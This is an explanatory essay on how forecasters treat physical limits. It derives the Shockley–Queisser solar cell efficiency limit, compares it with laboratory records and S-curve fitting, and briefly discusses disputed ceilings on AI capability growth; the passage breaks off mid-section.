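# Physical limits in technology forecasting: the Shockley–Queisser limit and claimed limits on machine intelligence

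## What a limit is and how forecasters use one

The Shockley–Queisser limit is the largest share of sunlight that physics allows a solar cell with one light-absorbing material to turn into electricity, however well the cell is built. The physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser first calculated it in 1961. Penn State's *Lesson 4*, a university course text on solar cells, gives the figure now in common use, an efficiency of 33.7%.

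Even so, world solar capacity grew from 2.3 terawatts (2.3 trillion watts) at the end of 2024 to nearly 3 terawatts by the end of 2025, according to *Snapshot 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026).

A forecaster who read Shockley and Queisser's paper in 1961 and accepted it would have known of a hard ceiling on the efficiency of solar panels. That ceiling might have mattered a good deal to the solar industry of 2025. Efficiency is separate from the number of panels, but it affects how much electricity each panel yields and therefore what the electricity costs. Whenever someone argues that a technology must slow down because a limit lies ahead, as people now do about machine intelligence, a forecaster has to work out whether that limit is a reason to expect progress to stop.

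### Bounds, engineering obstacles and unproven limits

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "limit" for several things that deserve different treatment.

A *bound* is a proved statement that some measured quantity cannot pass a stated value if certain assumptions hold. For example, a driver wants to average 60 km/h over two kilometres but covers the first at 30 km/h. The whole trip would take two minutes at 60 km/h, and she has already spent two minutes, so she cannot reach that average however fast she drives the second kilometre. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about engines or roads.

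The bound assumes that the trip is two kilometres long. If she takes a detour that makes it four, she can still average 60 by driving the remaining three kilometres at 90. The bound was correct, but it does not apply to the longer trip. Solar engineers do something similar when they build tandem cells, which stack materials that absorb different parts of the spectrum. Tandem cells have passed 33.7% in experiments, as Penn State notes, but the limit still holds for cells with one absorbing material.

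An *engineering obstacle* is a difficulty that stops present designs, though no known law implies that it must stop every design. One example is a phone that needs charging every night. Its battery chemistry, its screen and the size of a pocket all contribute, and a designer could change any of them. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review of the limits on computer hardware, similarly writes that engineering obstacles "limit specific technologies and choices."

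It can be hard to tell an obstacle from a bound. Markov's example is the diffraction limit, a formula for the smallest spot into which a lens can focus light. It seemed to rule out printing features as small as 65 nanometres with chipmakers' lasers, which had a wavelength of 193 nanometres. But chipmakers used those lasers for several generations of chips beyond that point, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The formula's optics were correct, but inferring the smallest printable feature from the smallest focused spot wrongly assumed that the stencil had to look like the printed image.

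An *unproven limit* is a ceiling that someone asserts from failures, trends or intuition, without deriving it from accepted laws or theorems. For example, a learner who has failed her driving test four times may conclude that she will never pass. She could be right, and the four failures are evidence for her conclusion, but she has no argument that rules out passing on a later attempt.

These categories describe what people have shown, so a limit can move from one to another. Someone may later prove a hunch, or disprove it by building what it ruled out. Markov points out that the difficulties engineers meet in a new technology may be signs of an undiscovered limit.

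Where a bound exists, forecasters can measure the *headroom*, the gap between present performance and the bound. A single-material solar cell with an efficiency of 25% has 8.7 percentage points of headroom, so its output could rise by about a third at most. Engineers may never achieve the improvement that physics allows. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that physics allows a computer to do, but cautioned that there was "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained." He was equally wary of assuming that they were out of reach, because builders of small quantum computers had already reached some of them in a restricted setting. Markov adds that many bounds on computing are loose, meaning that they lie far above anything engineers can currently reach. A forecaster can infer very little from a loose bound about how much of the headroom engineers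 will use.

### How a solar cell works

Light carries energy in packets called photons, and the colour of the light determines how much energy each photon carries. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. A photon of deep red light carries about 1.8 eV, and a photon of violet light about 3.1 eV.

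A solar cell absorbs photons in a semiconductor, a material whose electrons stay bound in place until something gives them enough energy to move. The smallest photon energy that will free an electron is the material's *band gap*, which is about 1.1 eV for silicon, the usual material. A photon with less energy than the band gap frees no electrons, and one with more frees only one, however energetic it is. The surplus energy turns into heat. In an example from Penn State, a 2 eV photon strikes silicon and uses 1.1 eV to free an electron, and the cell loses the other 0.9 eV as heat. The same photon would not free an electron in copper oxide, which has a band gap of 2.1 eV.

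A freed electron leaves behind a vacancy called a hole, and if the electron drops back into a hole before it leaves the cell (recombination), the captured energy is lost. To prevent this, manufacturers join two layers of semiconductor containing different impurities. An electric field forms at the junction and pulls electrons one way and holes the other. The electrons then flow through a wire connecting the two sides, and this current is the cell's useful output. A cell with one absorbing material, and so one band gap, is called a single-junction cell.

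Power is current multiplied by voltage, and the band gap affects both. The current depends on how many electrons the light frees. If *N* photons are absorbed each second on each square centimetre and every one frees an electron of charge *q*, the current per square centimetre is

*J* = *qN*.

The voltage cannot exceed the band gap energy divided by the electron's charge,

*V* ≤ *E*gap / *q*,

which for silicon comes to 1.1 volts. Real cells fall short of both figures.

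The two formulas imply a trade-off between current and voltage. With a small band gap, most photons in sunlight have enough energy to free an electron, so the current is large, but each electron comes out at a low voltage and much of the light's energy ends up as heat. With a large band gap, the voltage is high, but most photons have too little energy to free an electron. A designer limited to one material has to choose a single band gap as a compromise. Efficiency measures how good that compromise is. The US Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic Cell Basics* defines it as the electrical power coming out of the cell compared with the power of the light shining on it.

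### Trend extrapolation and the S-curve

A forecaster can also ignore the physics and use *trend extrapolation*, which means continuing a measured rate of change. According to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), world production of solar cells grew by 29.6% a year between 2014 and 2025. At that rate, production doubles about every 2.7 years. If this growth continued from the 878 gigawatts made in 2025, factories would make nearly 12 terawatts of cells in 2035 and about 157 terawatts in 2045. The 2045 figure is absurd, because that single year's production would be about twice the total capacity installed worldwide by 2050 in even ambitious scenarios.

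So the growth has to bend somewhere, and the usual picture of a bending trend is the *S-curve*: growth that starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. An epidemic behaves roughly like this. Each case produces several more until the virus begins to run out of people to infect. The standard equation is the logistic curve,

*f*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *m* is the midpoint, the moment at which the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops accelerating.

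If the ceiling is in the equation, why not fit the curve to the data and read it off? The difficulty is that long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the curve is practically the same as

*f*(*t*) ≈ *K*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*).

This is plain exponential growth. The ceiling appears only in the combination *K*e^(−*rm*), so a forecaster can double *K*, push the midpoint back by one doubling time, and get the same early curve. Early data are good evidence about *r* and almost no evidence about *K*. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and at first roughly double every year:

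| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

One S-curve has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's, but in year 3 the two differ by about 6%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

Statisticians find the same thing when they fit curves to artificial data with a known ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle stages of logistic growth gave a good estimate of the starting size but left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. Some forecasters hold that no estimate of the ceiling is reliable before growth reaches its midpoint. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) mentions this view but does not settle whether it is correct.

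Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, is more hopeful, and draws on 22 years of fitting two or three logistic curves a day. When the data cover about half the curve and each point has an uncertainty of 10%, Modis puts the error on the ceiling at plus or minus 20%, with 95% confidence. That estimate is quite usable, but it assumes that the growth is logistic and that the forecaster knows she has seen half of it. Modis also warns that fitting programs tend to make the curve level off as early and as low as the procedure allows. Even after correcting for this bias, Modis made a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates that proved 18% too low ten years later.

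The assumption that growth is logistic may be the weakest part, because the logistic equation describes just one of the many ways growth can slow. The essay *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, from the discussion site LessWrong, plots several curves that start from the same point with the same slope and differ only in how their growth slows. One never levels off, and the others level off at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2.

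A recent dispute about AI shows how widely forecasters can disagree about when an S-curve will bend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a system completes on half its attempts. In 2025 it reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and that an S-curve fitted to the data would not bend until far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Part of the difference probably comes from scale. METR fitted its exponential trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the time horizon itself, which gives the last few models far more weight.

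A logistic curve is at half its final height at its midpoint. The best systems of mid-2025 could handle tasks of an hour or two, so this fit implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. That fits poorly with a curve that began to flatten in mid-2025. Ge and colleagues had, however, offered the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and had said that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

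They also suggest that a long exponential may be several S-curves in succession. They prove that if overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following an S-curve that takes off somewhat later than the last, the total keeps growing roughly exponentially until the final one reaches its midpoint. On this view, the trend lasts as long as somebody keeps inventing the next technology, so a forecaster who is right about one technology's ceiling can still be wrong about the trend.

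When the data don't reveal a trend's ceiling, a forecaster can try to understand the process that produces the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early, recommends this approach. A bound is useful here because it gives a value for the ceiling, *K*, that doesn't depend on the shape of the early data, as long as the bound applies to the quantity being forecast.

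### From solar cells to machine intelligence

That proviso is already disputed for machine intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's remark that "there are many fundamental limits within the universe," and lists some that apply to computers: the speed of light, quantum noise, and the energy that computation needs. The list also covers software. Programmers have solved checkers, for example, so programs can already play it perfectly and no future system can play it better. Some of these are bounds in the strict sense, but they apply to processor speed or to play at one game, and it takes further argument to show that they limit intelligence. Other people infer a ceiling from current systems' mistakes, or from a curve that seems to be flattening, as in the dispute over time horizons.

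The Shockley–Queisser limit is a good place to begin because its derivation, the laboratory results and the market record are all available, so we can examine what it constrained and what it didn't. Forecasters have a harder job with other stalled technologies, where they must distinguish a bound from an engineering obstacle before engineers have settled the question. They must also work out what someone claiming a ceiling on machine intelligence would have to produce to show that it is real.

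## How the Shockley–Queisser limit is derived

During the 1950s, several physicists calculated the best efficiency a solar cell could reach for each band gap. Their predictions had become "generally accepted as theoretical limits" by the time Shockley and Queisser (1961) proposed a different limit in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*.

### The semiempirical limit

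The earlier calculations took some of their inputs from measurements on existing cells, including the carrier lifetime, which is the time a freed electron typically survives before it drops back into a hole. A cell whose electrons survive longer can hold more of them at once, which raises its voltage and therefore its efficiency. But the lifetime depends on how pure and well ordered the crystal is, so a manufacturer who grows a cleaner crystal may be able to exceed a ceiling calculated from the lifetimes of 1950s silicon.

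This ceiling came from an engineering obstacle that researchers had mistaken for a physical limit. Shockley and Queisser called the ceiling the *semiempirical limit* and wrote that accepting it was "not theoretically justified."

Shockley and Queisser's limit was higher than the semiempirical one it replaced, by up to about 50% over the band gaps of most interest. They thought the change mattered less for the limit itself than for the headroom, the gap between the limit and the best existing cells. If the best cell has an efficiency of 14% and the limit moves from 21% to 30%, the limit rises by less than half, but the headroom more than doubles, from 7 percentage points to 16. Shockley and Queisser wrote that their limit might lie more than twice as far above the cells of the day as the old one did, "suggesting much greater possible improvement." Later silicon cells supported this view by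 exceeding the semiempirical limit for silicon. Laboratory cells have reached 26.7%, according to Nayak, Mahesh and colleagues in *Photovoltaic Solar Cell Technologies*.

The best-known limit in solar energy was originally an argument for optimism. A forecaster who trusted the accepted ceiling in 1960 would have expected progress to stop too early. The mistake would have been hard to spot because the old predictions agreed fairly well with measured efficiencies. But that agreement was weak evidence for a ceiling, since the calculations used constants measured on real cells and were therefore almost bound to match them.

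Shockley and Queisser compared the situation to running a steam power plant without knowing the second law of thermodynamics, which caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. An engineer could still calculate the efficiency of a particular plant quite well. But she could not say how much she might gain from smoother bearings or better heat exchangers, because she would not know what a perfect plant could do. The second law supplies that figure from just two temperatures, that of the heat source and that of the surroundings. The two physicists wanted a figure of the same kind for solar cells, where electrical resistance and reflected light play the part of friction. (They were careful to add that their own result was in no way as important as the second law.)

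A solar cell also works between two temperatures, the sun's and its own. They took these as 6000 kelvin and 300 kelvin, the second being about room temperature. The second law alone would then allow an efficiency of (6000 − 300) / 6000, or 95%. A flat cell in ordinary sunlight cannot come anywhere near that, and the derivation finds out how near it can come by multiplying three fractions:

efficiency = *u* × *v* × *m*.

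Here *u* is the share of the sunlight's energy that remains if each absorbed photon contributes only the band gap energy, *v* is the cell's highest voltage as a fraction of the band gap voltage, and *m* accounts for the cell being unable to deliver its highest voltage and largest current at the same time.

### Ultimate efficiency: what one band gap can take from sunlight

Suppose three photons, with energies of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 eV, strike a cell with a band gap of 1.1 eV. Their energies total 5.3 eV. The 0.8 eV photon frees no electron, and the other two yield only the gap energy of 1.1 eV each, so the cell keeps 2.2 eV, or 42% of the total.

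To repeat this sum for sunlight, one needs to know how many photons the sun emits at each energy. Shockley and Queisser treated the sun as a black body, an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it and whose own glow depends only on its temperature. Planck's law gives the number of photons that a black body emits at each energy. Let *x* be the band gap divided by *kT*, where *T* is the sun's temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Then

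*u* = *x* ∫ₓ^∞ [*y*² / (e^*y* − 1)] d*y* ÷ ∫₀^∞ [*y*³ / (e^*y* − 1)] d*y*.

The expression before the division sign counts the photons above the gap and credits each with the gap energy. The one after it adds up all the energy in the light. At 6000 kelvin *kT* is 0.517 eV, so a gap of 1.1 eV makes *x* equal to 2.13. The two integrals come to 1.339 and 6.494, and

*u* = 2.13 × 1.339 / 6.494 = 0.439.

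Photons that pass straight through account for 20.6% of the sunlight's energy, and surplus energy that turns into heat accounts for another 35.5%.

Shockley and Queisser called *u* the ultimate efficiency. It peaks at about 44% for a band gap close to silicon's 1.1 eV and falls to zero for very small and very large gaps.

Others had calculated the ultimate efficiency before Shockley and Queisser. Markvart (2019), in *Ideal Solar Cell Efficiencies*, traces the calculation to a 1955 paper by Trivich and Flinn, published six years before Shockley and Queisser's. Shockley and Queisser noted that a German physicist, H. A. Müser, had put the peak at about 47%, and that researchers at General Atomic and General Electric had derived similar results in internal reports. The ultimate efficiency alone would set the limit at 44%. Shockley and Queisser also calculated how much voltage a cell must lose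 at room temperature, however good its material, and this was their own contribution.

### A cell that absorbs light must also emit it

Imagine a solar cell in a closed, dark box, both at 300 kelvin. Like everything at that temperature, the walls glow faintly, almost entirely in the far infrared. A tiny fraction of the photons have more than 1.1 eV, and when they reach the cell they free electrons. If the cell absorbed these photons and emitted none, it would keep gaining energy from surroundings no warmer than itself, which the second law forbids. So it must emit photons above 1.1 eV exactly as fast as it absorbs them.

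In thermal equilibrium, every microscopic process runs at the same rate as its reverse, a principle physicists call *detailed balance*. The reverse of absorption is radiative recombination, in which an electron drops back into a hole and emits a photon. Manufacturers can hope to eliminate other kinds of recombination by removing the crystal defects that cause them, but they cannot eliminate radiative recombination, because a material that can absorb light above its band gap can also emit it.

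Planck's law also gives the size of this unavoidable loss. At 300 kelvin, each square centimetre of surface emits about 1,075 photons above 1.1 eV every second, a rate called *Q*c. A flat cell with two exposed faces emits twice as many, about 2,150 a second for each square centimetre of cell.

When the cell is in sunlight with nothing connected to its terminals, the freed electrons have nowhere to go, so they build up. The more electrons and holes there are, the more often they meet and recombine. At a voltage *V* between the terminals, the recombination rate is e^(*qV*/*kT*) times the rate in the dark box, where *T* is the temperature of the cell and *kT*/*q* is 0.02585 volts. The voltage stops rising when the cell emits photons as fast as it absorbs them.

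Each square centimetre of the sun's surface emits about 1.83 × 10²² photons above 1.1 eV every second. Call this *Q*s. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth it has spread out, and a square centimetre facing the sun receives only about one part in 46,000 of that, or 4 × 10¹⁷ photons a second. Setting absorption equal to emission gives

4 × 10¹⁷ = 2,150 × e^(*qV*/*kT*).

Solving for *V* gives the paper's general formula for the open-circuit voltage, the voltage of a cell with nothing connected:

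*V* = (*kT*/*q*) ln(*f* *Q*s / *Q*c).

The factor *f* combines the spreading of the sunlight with the cell's two emitting faces. It is half of one part in 46,000, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁵. With the numbers above, *f* *Q*s / *Q*c is about 1.85 × 10¹⁴, its natural logarithm is 32.85, and *V* is 0.849 volts. The band gap voltage is 1.1 volts, so

*v* = 0.849 / 1.1 = 0.772.

The voltage falls only logarithmically as recombination increases. If only a tenth of the recombination in a cell gives off light that escapes, recombination is ten times as fast as it has to be, but the cell loses only (*kT*/*q*) ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. In 1961, Shockley and Queisser estimated that the recombination currents of actual silicon cells were about ten orders of magnitude above the radiative minimum. They wrote that nobody knew how closely any existing material could approach the ideal, and that silicon cells did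 not follow the relation between current and voltage that existing theories predicted.

Detailed balance holds in thermal equilibrium, as in the dark box, but a cell in sunlight is not in equilibrium. The derivation assumes that the equilibrium rates can be carried over to the illuminated cell, as Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*. The simple exponential is also an approximation. In *The Shockley-Queisser limit*, a worked calculation with computer code, Byrnes compares it with a more accurate formula and finds the difference negligible unless the band gap is below about 0.2 eV, far smaller than in any ordinary solar cell.

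### Where the missing voltage goes

The cell has given up a quarter of a volt, and it is worth knowing why, because the reason determines whether a designer can get any of it back. Nayak and colleagues write the open-circuit voltage as a sum of separate terms. For the 1.1 eV cell these come to:

| Contribution | Volts |
|---|---|
| Band gap voltage | 1.10 |
| Second-law loss, 300/6000 of the gap | −0.055 |
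| Wider spread of photon energies from the hotter sun | +0.10 |
| Sunlight arrives from a small disc, but the cell emits in all directions | −0.28 |
| Emission from the rear face as well as the front | −0.02 |
| Open-circuit voltage | 0.85 |

By far the largest loss comes from geometry. The sun is a small disc in the sky, so its light arrives from almost a single direction, but the cell emits light in every direction. Energy loses some of its capacity to do work when it spreads out this way, much as heat does when it flows from a hot object to a cooler one.

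Guillemoles and colleagues labelled the drop from the band gap to the working voltage "isothermal dissipation" and described it as the work of transferring charge between the contacts. Markvart replied that the largest part, 0.28 volts, is optical. Both descriptions lead to the same efficiency, but Markvart's makes it clearer that a designer could recover the 0.28 volts with a lens that made the sun appear to fill the whole sky, but not with better contacts.

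Nayak and colleagues find that, for band gaps between 1 and 2.5 eV, the open-circuit voltage at room temperature is approximately 0.941*E* − 0.171 volts, where *E* is the band gap in eV. Subtracting a fixed amount reduces a small voltage by a larger fraction than a large one, so *v* rises with the band gap.

### Drawing power from the cell

A cell with nothing connected has its highest voltage but delivers no current, and so no power. If a plain wire joins its terminals, the current is largest but the voltage is zero, so it again delivers no power. A useful load has to hold the cell between these extremes.

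The current is the rate at which sunlight frees electrons minus the rate at which they recombine. As the voltage rises from zero, the current hardly changes at first because recombination is far too slow to matter. But recombination grows exponentially with voltage, so the current falls steeply near the open-circuit voltage. The cell produces the most power at a voltage just below this steep fall.

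To find it, measure voltages in units of *kT*/*q*. The open-circuit voltage is then *z*oc = 32.85. Setting the derivative of power with respect to voltage to zero gives a condition on the best voltage, *z*m:

*z*oc = *z*m + ln(1 + *z*m).

The solution is *z*m = 29.44, or 0.761 volts, which is 89.6% of the open-circuit voltage. At that point the cell still delivers a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + *z*m) of its largest current, or 96.7%. The other 3.3% of the freed electrons recombine, and their energy leaves the cell as light. Multiplying the two percentages gives

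*m* = 0.896 × 0.967 = 0.867.

Engineers now usually call *m* the fill factor.

### The limit at each band gap

The three fractions together give

0.439 × 0.772 × 0.867 = 0.294.

The abstract of the 1961 paper gives the result as 30% for a gap of 1.1 eV. Repeating the calculation for other gaps, with the same sun and the same cell temperature, produces the curve for which the paper is known:

| Band gap (eV) | *u* | *v* | *m* | Efficiency limit |
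|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 20.9% |
| 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 29.4% |
| 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 30.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 29.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 24.2% |

The ultimate efficiency *u* peaks at a band gap near 1.1 eV, but the complete limit peaks around 1.3 eV. Between those gaps, *u* barely falls because it is almost flat near its peak, while *v* and *m* keep rising. The complete limit also has a broad peak, so a material with a gap of 1.6 eV has a limit almost as high as silicon's.

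The band gap is the only property of the cell material that the calculation uses. Nayak and colleagues list the only inputs as the energy at which absorption begins, the spectrum of the sunlight and the temperature of the cell. This is why the limit did not need revising as materials improved. Purer silicon lengthened the carrier lifetimes on which the semiempirical limit depended, but the Shockley–Queisser calculation relies instead on the temperature of the sun and Planck's law.

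### Why later figures are higher

The usual modern figure is 33.7%, not 30%. The physics in the two calculations is the same, but three of the conditions differ.

In the 1961 calculation, light escapes from both faces of the cell. Placing a mirror behind the cell halves this emission and raises the voltage by (*kT*/*q*) ln 2, or 18 millivolts. Markvart also describes this effect. For a gap of 1.1 eV, it raises the limit from 29.4% to 30.0%.

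The spectrum makes a bigger difference. Sunlight at the ground differs slightly from black-body light because the atmosphere absorbs some of it, much of it infrared that silicon could not have used. Byrnes repeats the calculation with a standard measured spectrum and a rear mirror. For a band gap of 1.1 eV, photons below the gap carry 18.7% of the energy and 32.5% is lost as surplus heat, both a little less than under the black-body sun. The ultimate efficiency rises from 44% to nearly 49%, and the limit becomes 32.8%. In Byrnes's calculation, when this ideal cell is delivering power, unavoidable recombination loses only 1.6% of the incoming energy, while 14.1% is lost because the working voltage is below the band gap voltage.

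The last change is to use the best band gap for the measured spectrum, 1.34 eV, instead of 1.1 eV. This adds roughly another percentage point and brings the limit to 33.7%. A slightly lower peak of 33.16% is also cited for the same gap. A mirror would account for almost all of the difference. Such a cell delivers its power at just under 1 volt, so the extra 18 millivolts from a mirror would raise its output by a little under 2%, bringing the efficiency from 33.16% to close to 33.7%.

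Guillemoles and colleagues likewise give a maximum of 30% for a black-body sun at 5800 kelvin and 33% for the spectrum at the ground. *Tabulated values of the Shockley-Queisser limit for single junction solar cells* (Rühle, 2016) lists the limit by band gap, so that researchers can look up the value for a particular material. In the guide by Guillemoles and colleagues, the limit is 33.0% for silicon and 33.2% for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor with a gap of 1.42 eV, but only 27.8% for a cell with a gap of 1.77 eV. How close a cell with an efficiency of 26% comes to the limit therefore depends on its material. It would be 1.8 points below the limit if its gap were 1.77 eV, and 7 points below if it were made of silicon.

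A forecaster given a single number for the limit should therefore ask which solar spectrum and which cell it applies to. A single-junction cell measured at 31% efficiency under the solar spectrum at ground level would not contradict the 1961 result, which was calculated for a different spectrum.

### What the limit assumes

The Shockley–Queisser limit is a bound, so it holds only under its assumptions. Cahen, one of the four authors of the 2019 guide, stresses that it belongs to a model with five of them, and that titles about "breaking" the barrier should raise eyebrows, given how firmly the model rests on thermodynamics. The five are:

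1. The cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron, leaving one hole.
3. Electrons and holes cool to the temperature of the cell before they do anything else.
4. Electrons and holes recombine only by giving off light.
5. The contacts are perfect. Each collects only electrons or only holes, and neither has any resistance.

The calculation also assumes that sunlight is not concentrated by lenses or mirrors, that the cell emits light in all directions, and that its temperature is 300 kelvin. The paper's title mentions a p–n junction, the usual two-layer structure, but Guillemoles and colleagues note that an efficient cell does not need one. The same limit applies to any arrangement that sends electrons to one contact and holes to the other.

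Some of the assumptions describe an ideal that real cells can only fall short of. A real cell reflects some light, has some resistance in its contacts, and loses electrons at crystal defects, where their energy becomes heat instead of light. Each of these faults lowers the efficiency, so the limit still holds even though no real cell is free of them.

Other assumptions define a particular design, and a different design can do better by departing from them:

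| Assumption | Kind | Effect of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption above the gap | Ideal condition | Less current |
| Recombination only by emitting light | Ideal condition | Lower voltage |
| Perfect contacts | Ideal condition | Less power reaches the load |
| One band gap | Part of the design | A second material can use energy that the first wastes |
| One electron per photon | Part of the design | Energetic photons can yield extra current |
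| Electrons cool to the cell's temperature | Part of the design | Surplus energy can add to the voltage |
| No concentration, emission in all directions | Part of the design | Higher voltage |
| Cell at 300 kelvin | Operating condition | Higher limit if colder, lower if hotter |

Temperature appears separately because changing it can raise or lower the limit. As a cell approaches absolute zero, its own emission above the gap falls towards zero, *v* and *m* both approach 1, and the limit rises towards the ultimate efficiency of 44%. Refrigerating a solar panel to achieve this would be impractical because the refrigerator would need power. Panels outdoors usually run hotter than 300 kelvin, and Guillemoles and colleagues estimate that this reduces their annual energy output by 2% to 10%, depending on the technology and location.

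The limit is derived by assuming that electrons lose their surplus energy before they leave the cell. Thermodynamics does not require this, and the limit does not cover a cell that uses the surplus, but such a cell is hard to build. Electrons in ordinary semiconductors lose the surplus in less than a trillionth of a second, according to Guillemoles and colleagues, whereas collecting them takes nanoseconds or longer. A designer would have to slow this cooling or speed up the collection by a factor of a thousand or more.

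Shockley and Queisser acknowledged several of these exceptions. They wrote in their introduction that reflectors could in principle bring a solar converter up to the second-law limit, and that their own limit applied to a flat cell without concentrators. According to PVEducation, an online solar textbook, sunlight can be concentrated at most about 46,300 times, at which point light as hot as the sun's reaches the cell from every direction. Shockley and Queisser's paper includes efficiency curves for stronger illumination, the highest of which peaks at just over 40%.

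Shockley and Queisser noted in a footnote that, in experiments, a photon with more than about three times the band gap energy had an appreciable chance of freeing two or more electrons. They expected this to raise the possible efficiency only slightly and left it out of their calculation. That expectation is consistent with their model of the sun as a 6000 kelvin black body. About 7% of the photons that a 1.1 eV cell absorbs from such a source carry more than 3.3 eV, so one additional electron from each would raise the current by about 7% and the limit from 29.4% to about 31.5%.

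The paper's derivation does not discuss tandem cells, but it states that the ultimate efficiency applies to any device whose photoelectric process has a single cutoff frequency, below which light has no effect. Tandem cells don't meet this condition, because a stack of two materials has two cutoff frequencies. An engineer reading the paper in 1961 would have learned that better crystals and contacts could raise the efficiency of a flat, uncooled silicon cell to about 30% but no further, and could have worked out which features of the cell to change to exceed that.

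## Laboratory solar cells compared with the limit

In the more than sixty years since Shockley and Queisser published their limit, no independent laboratory has confirmed a flat, uncooled cell with one absorbing material that reaches 35% efficiency in ordinary sunlight. If one did, either the derivation would contain a mistake or the cell would depart from one of the derivation's assumptions in a way nobody had noticed.

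### What counts as a record

A solar cell's efficiency is easy to mismeasure, especially when the cell is small. A laboratory divides the cell's electrical output by the power of the light falling on it, which it calculates from the cell's area. Suppose a researcher tests a square cell of 0.05 cm², about 2.2 mm on each side, and light also leaks in from a strip 0.1 mm wide around the edge. The cell then collects light from almost 19% more area than the researcher counted, so the researcher would measure a true efficiency of 23.6% as 28%. The same strip around a 140 cm² cell would add only 0.3% to the area.

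For this reason, researchers give most weight to certified results. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL) has plotted the best ones since 1976 in its *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*. The chart includes only cells that a recognised independent laboratory has measured at 25 °C, under a standard spectrum and over a defined area. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules and also requires an ordinary cell to have an area of at least 1 cm² to hold a record, though it lists some cells as small as 0.05 cm² as "notable exceptions." It also gives margins of error, which are about ±0.4 percentage points for the best silicon cells.

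### Cells with one absorbing material

The Chinese manufacturer LONGi holds the silicon record, having reached 28.13% in April 2026. China Daily's *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency* (2026) names the Institute for Solar Energy Research Hamelin, in Germany, as the certifying laboratory. LONGi's previous record, from January, was 28.04%. The difference is much smaller than the margin of error, although an error common to both measurements would not affect the comparison.

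Gallium arsenide does slightly better, at 29.1%. The other material that comes close is a perovskite, one of a family of crystalline materials that manufacturers can deposit as a very thin film. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports 28.0% for a Hainan University perovskite cell of the smallest area eligible for the tables.

| Material | Best certified cell | Area | Limit for its band gap | Headroom |
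|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium arsenide | 29.1% (2018) | 1.0 cm² | 33.2% | 4.1 points |
| Silicon | 28.1% (2026) | 140 cm² | 33.0% | 4.9 points |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (2026) | 0.05 cm² | roughly 30–32% | 2–4 points |

The limit for the perovskite is a range because these materials typically have band gaps between 1.5 and 1.6 eV, and the limit falls quite quickly over that interval.

The best cells come close to what the theory predicts and fall short for reasons that physicists can identify. This is stronger evidence for the limit than the fact that every cell stays below it, because bad cells stay below it too. Green and colleagues list the gallium arsenide cell's open-circuit voltage as 1.127 volts. The approximate formula from Nayak and colleagues gives a maximum of 1.165 volts for its band gap, so the cell reaches 97% of the ideal voltage. Its current falls somewhat further short, at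 about 94% of the ideal.

Silicon cells lose efficiency differently. A 27.8% cell that LONGi made in 2025 falls short of silicon's 33.0% limit almost entirely because of its low voltage. Its open-circuit voltage is 0.745 volts, which is 84% of the roughly 0.88 volts that the same formula allows, and its efficiency is also 84% of the limit.

Some records have stalled below the limit. Nobody has improved on the gallium arsenide record since 2018, although it is still 4 percentage points below the limit. The Dutch physics institute AMOLF's *Detailed Balance (DB) Charts*, which compare records with the detailed balance limit and were updated in July 2026, still show a 2014 result of 10.2% for amorphous silicon, which lacks a regular crystal structure. Something other than the Shockley–Queisser limit must have held these materials back, whether an engineering obstacle or a loss of interest.

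### Silicon's lower ceiling

Crystal defects, which manufacturers can remove, account for some of silicon's missing voltage. Another loss would remain even in a perfect silicon crystal.

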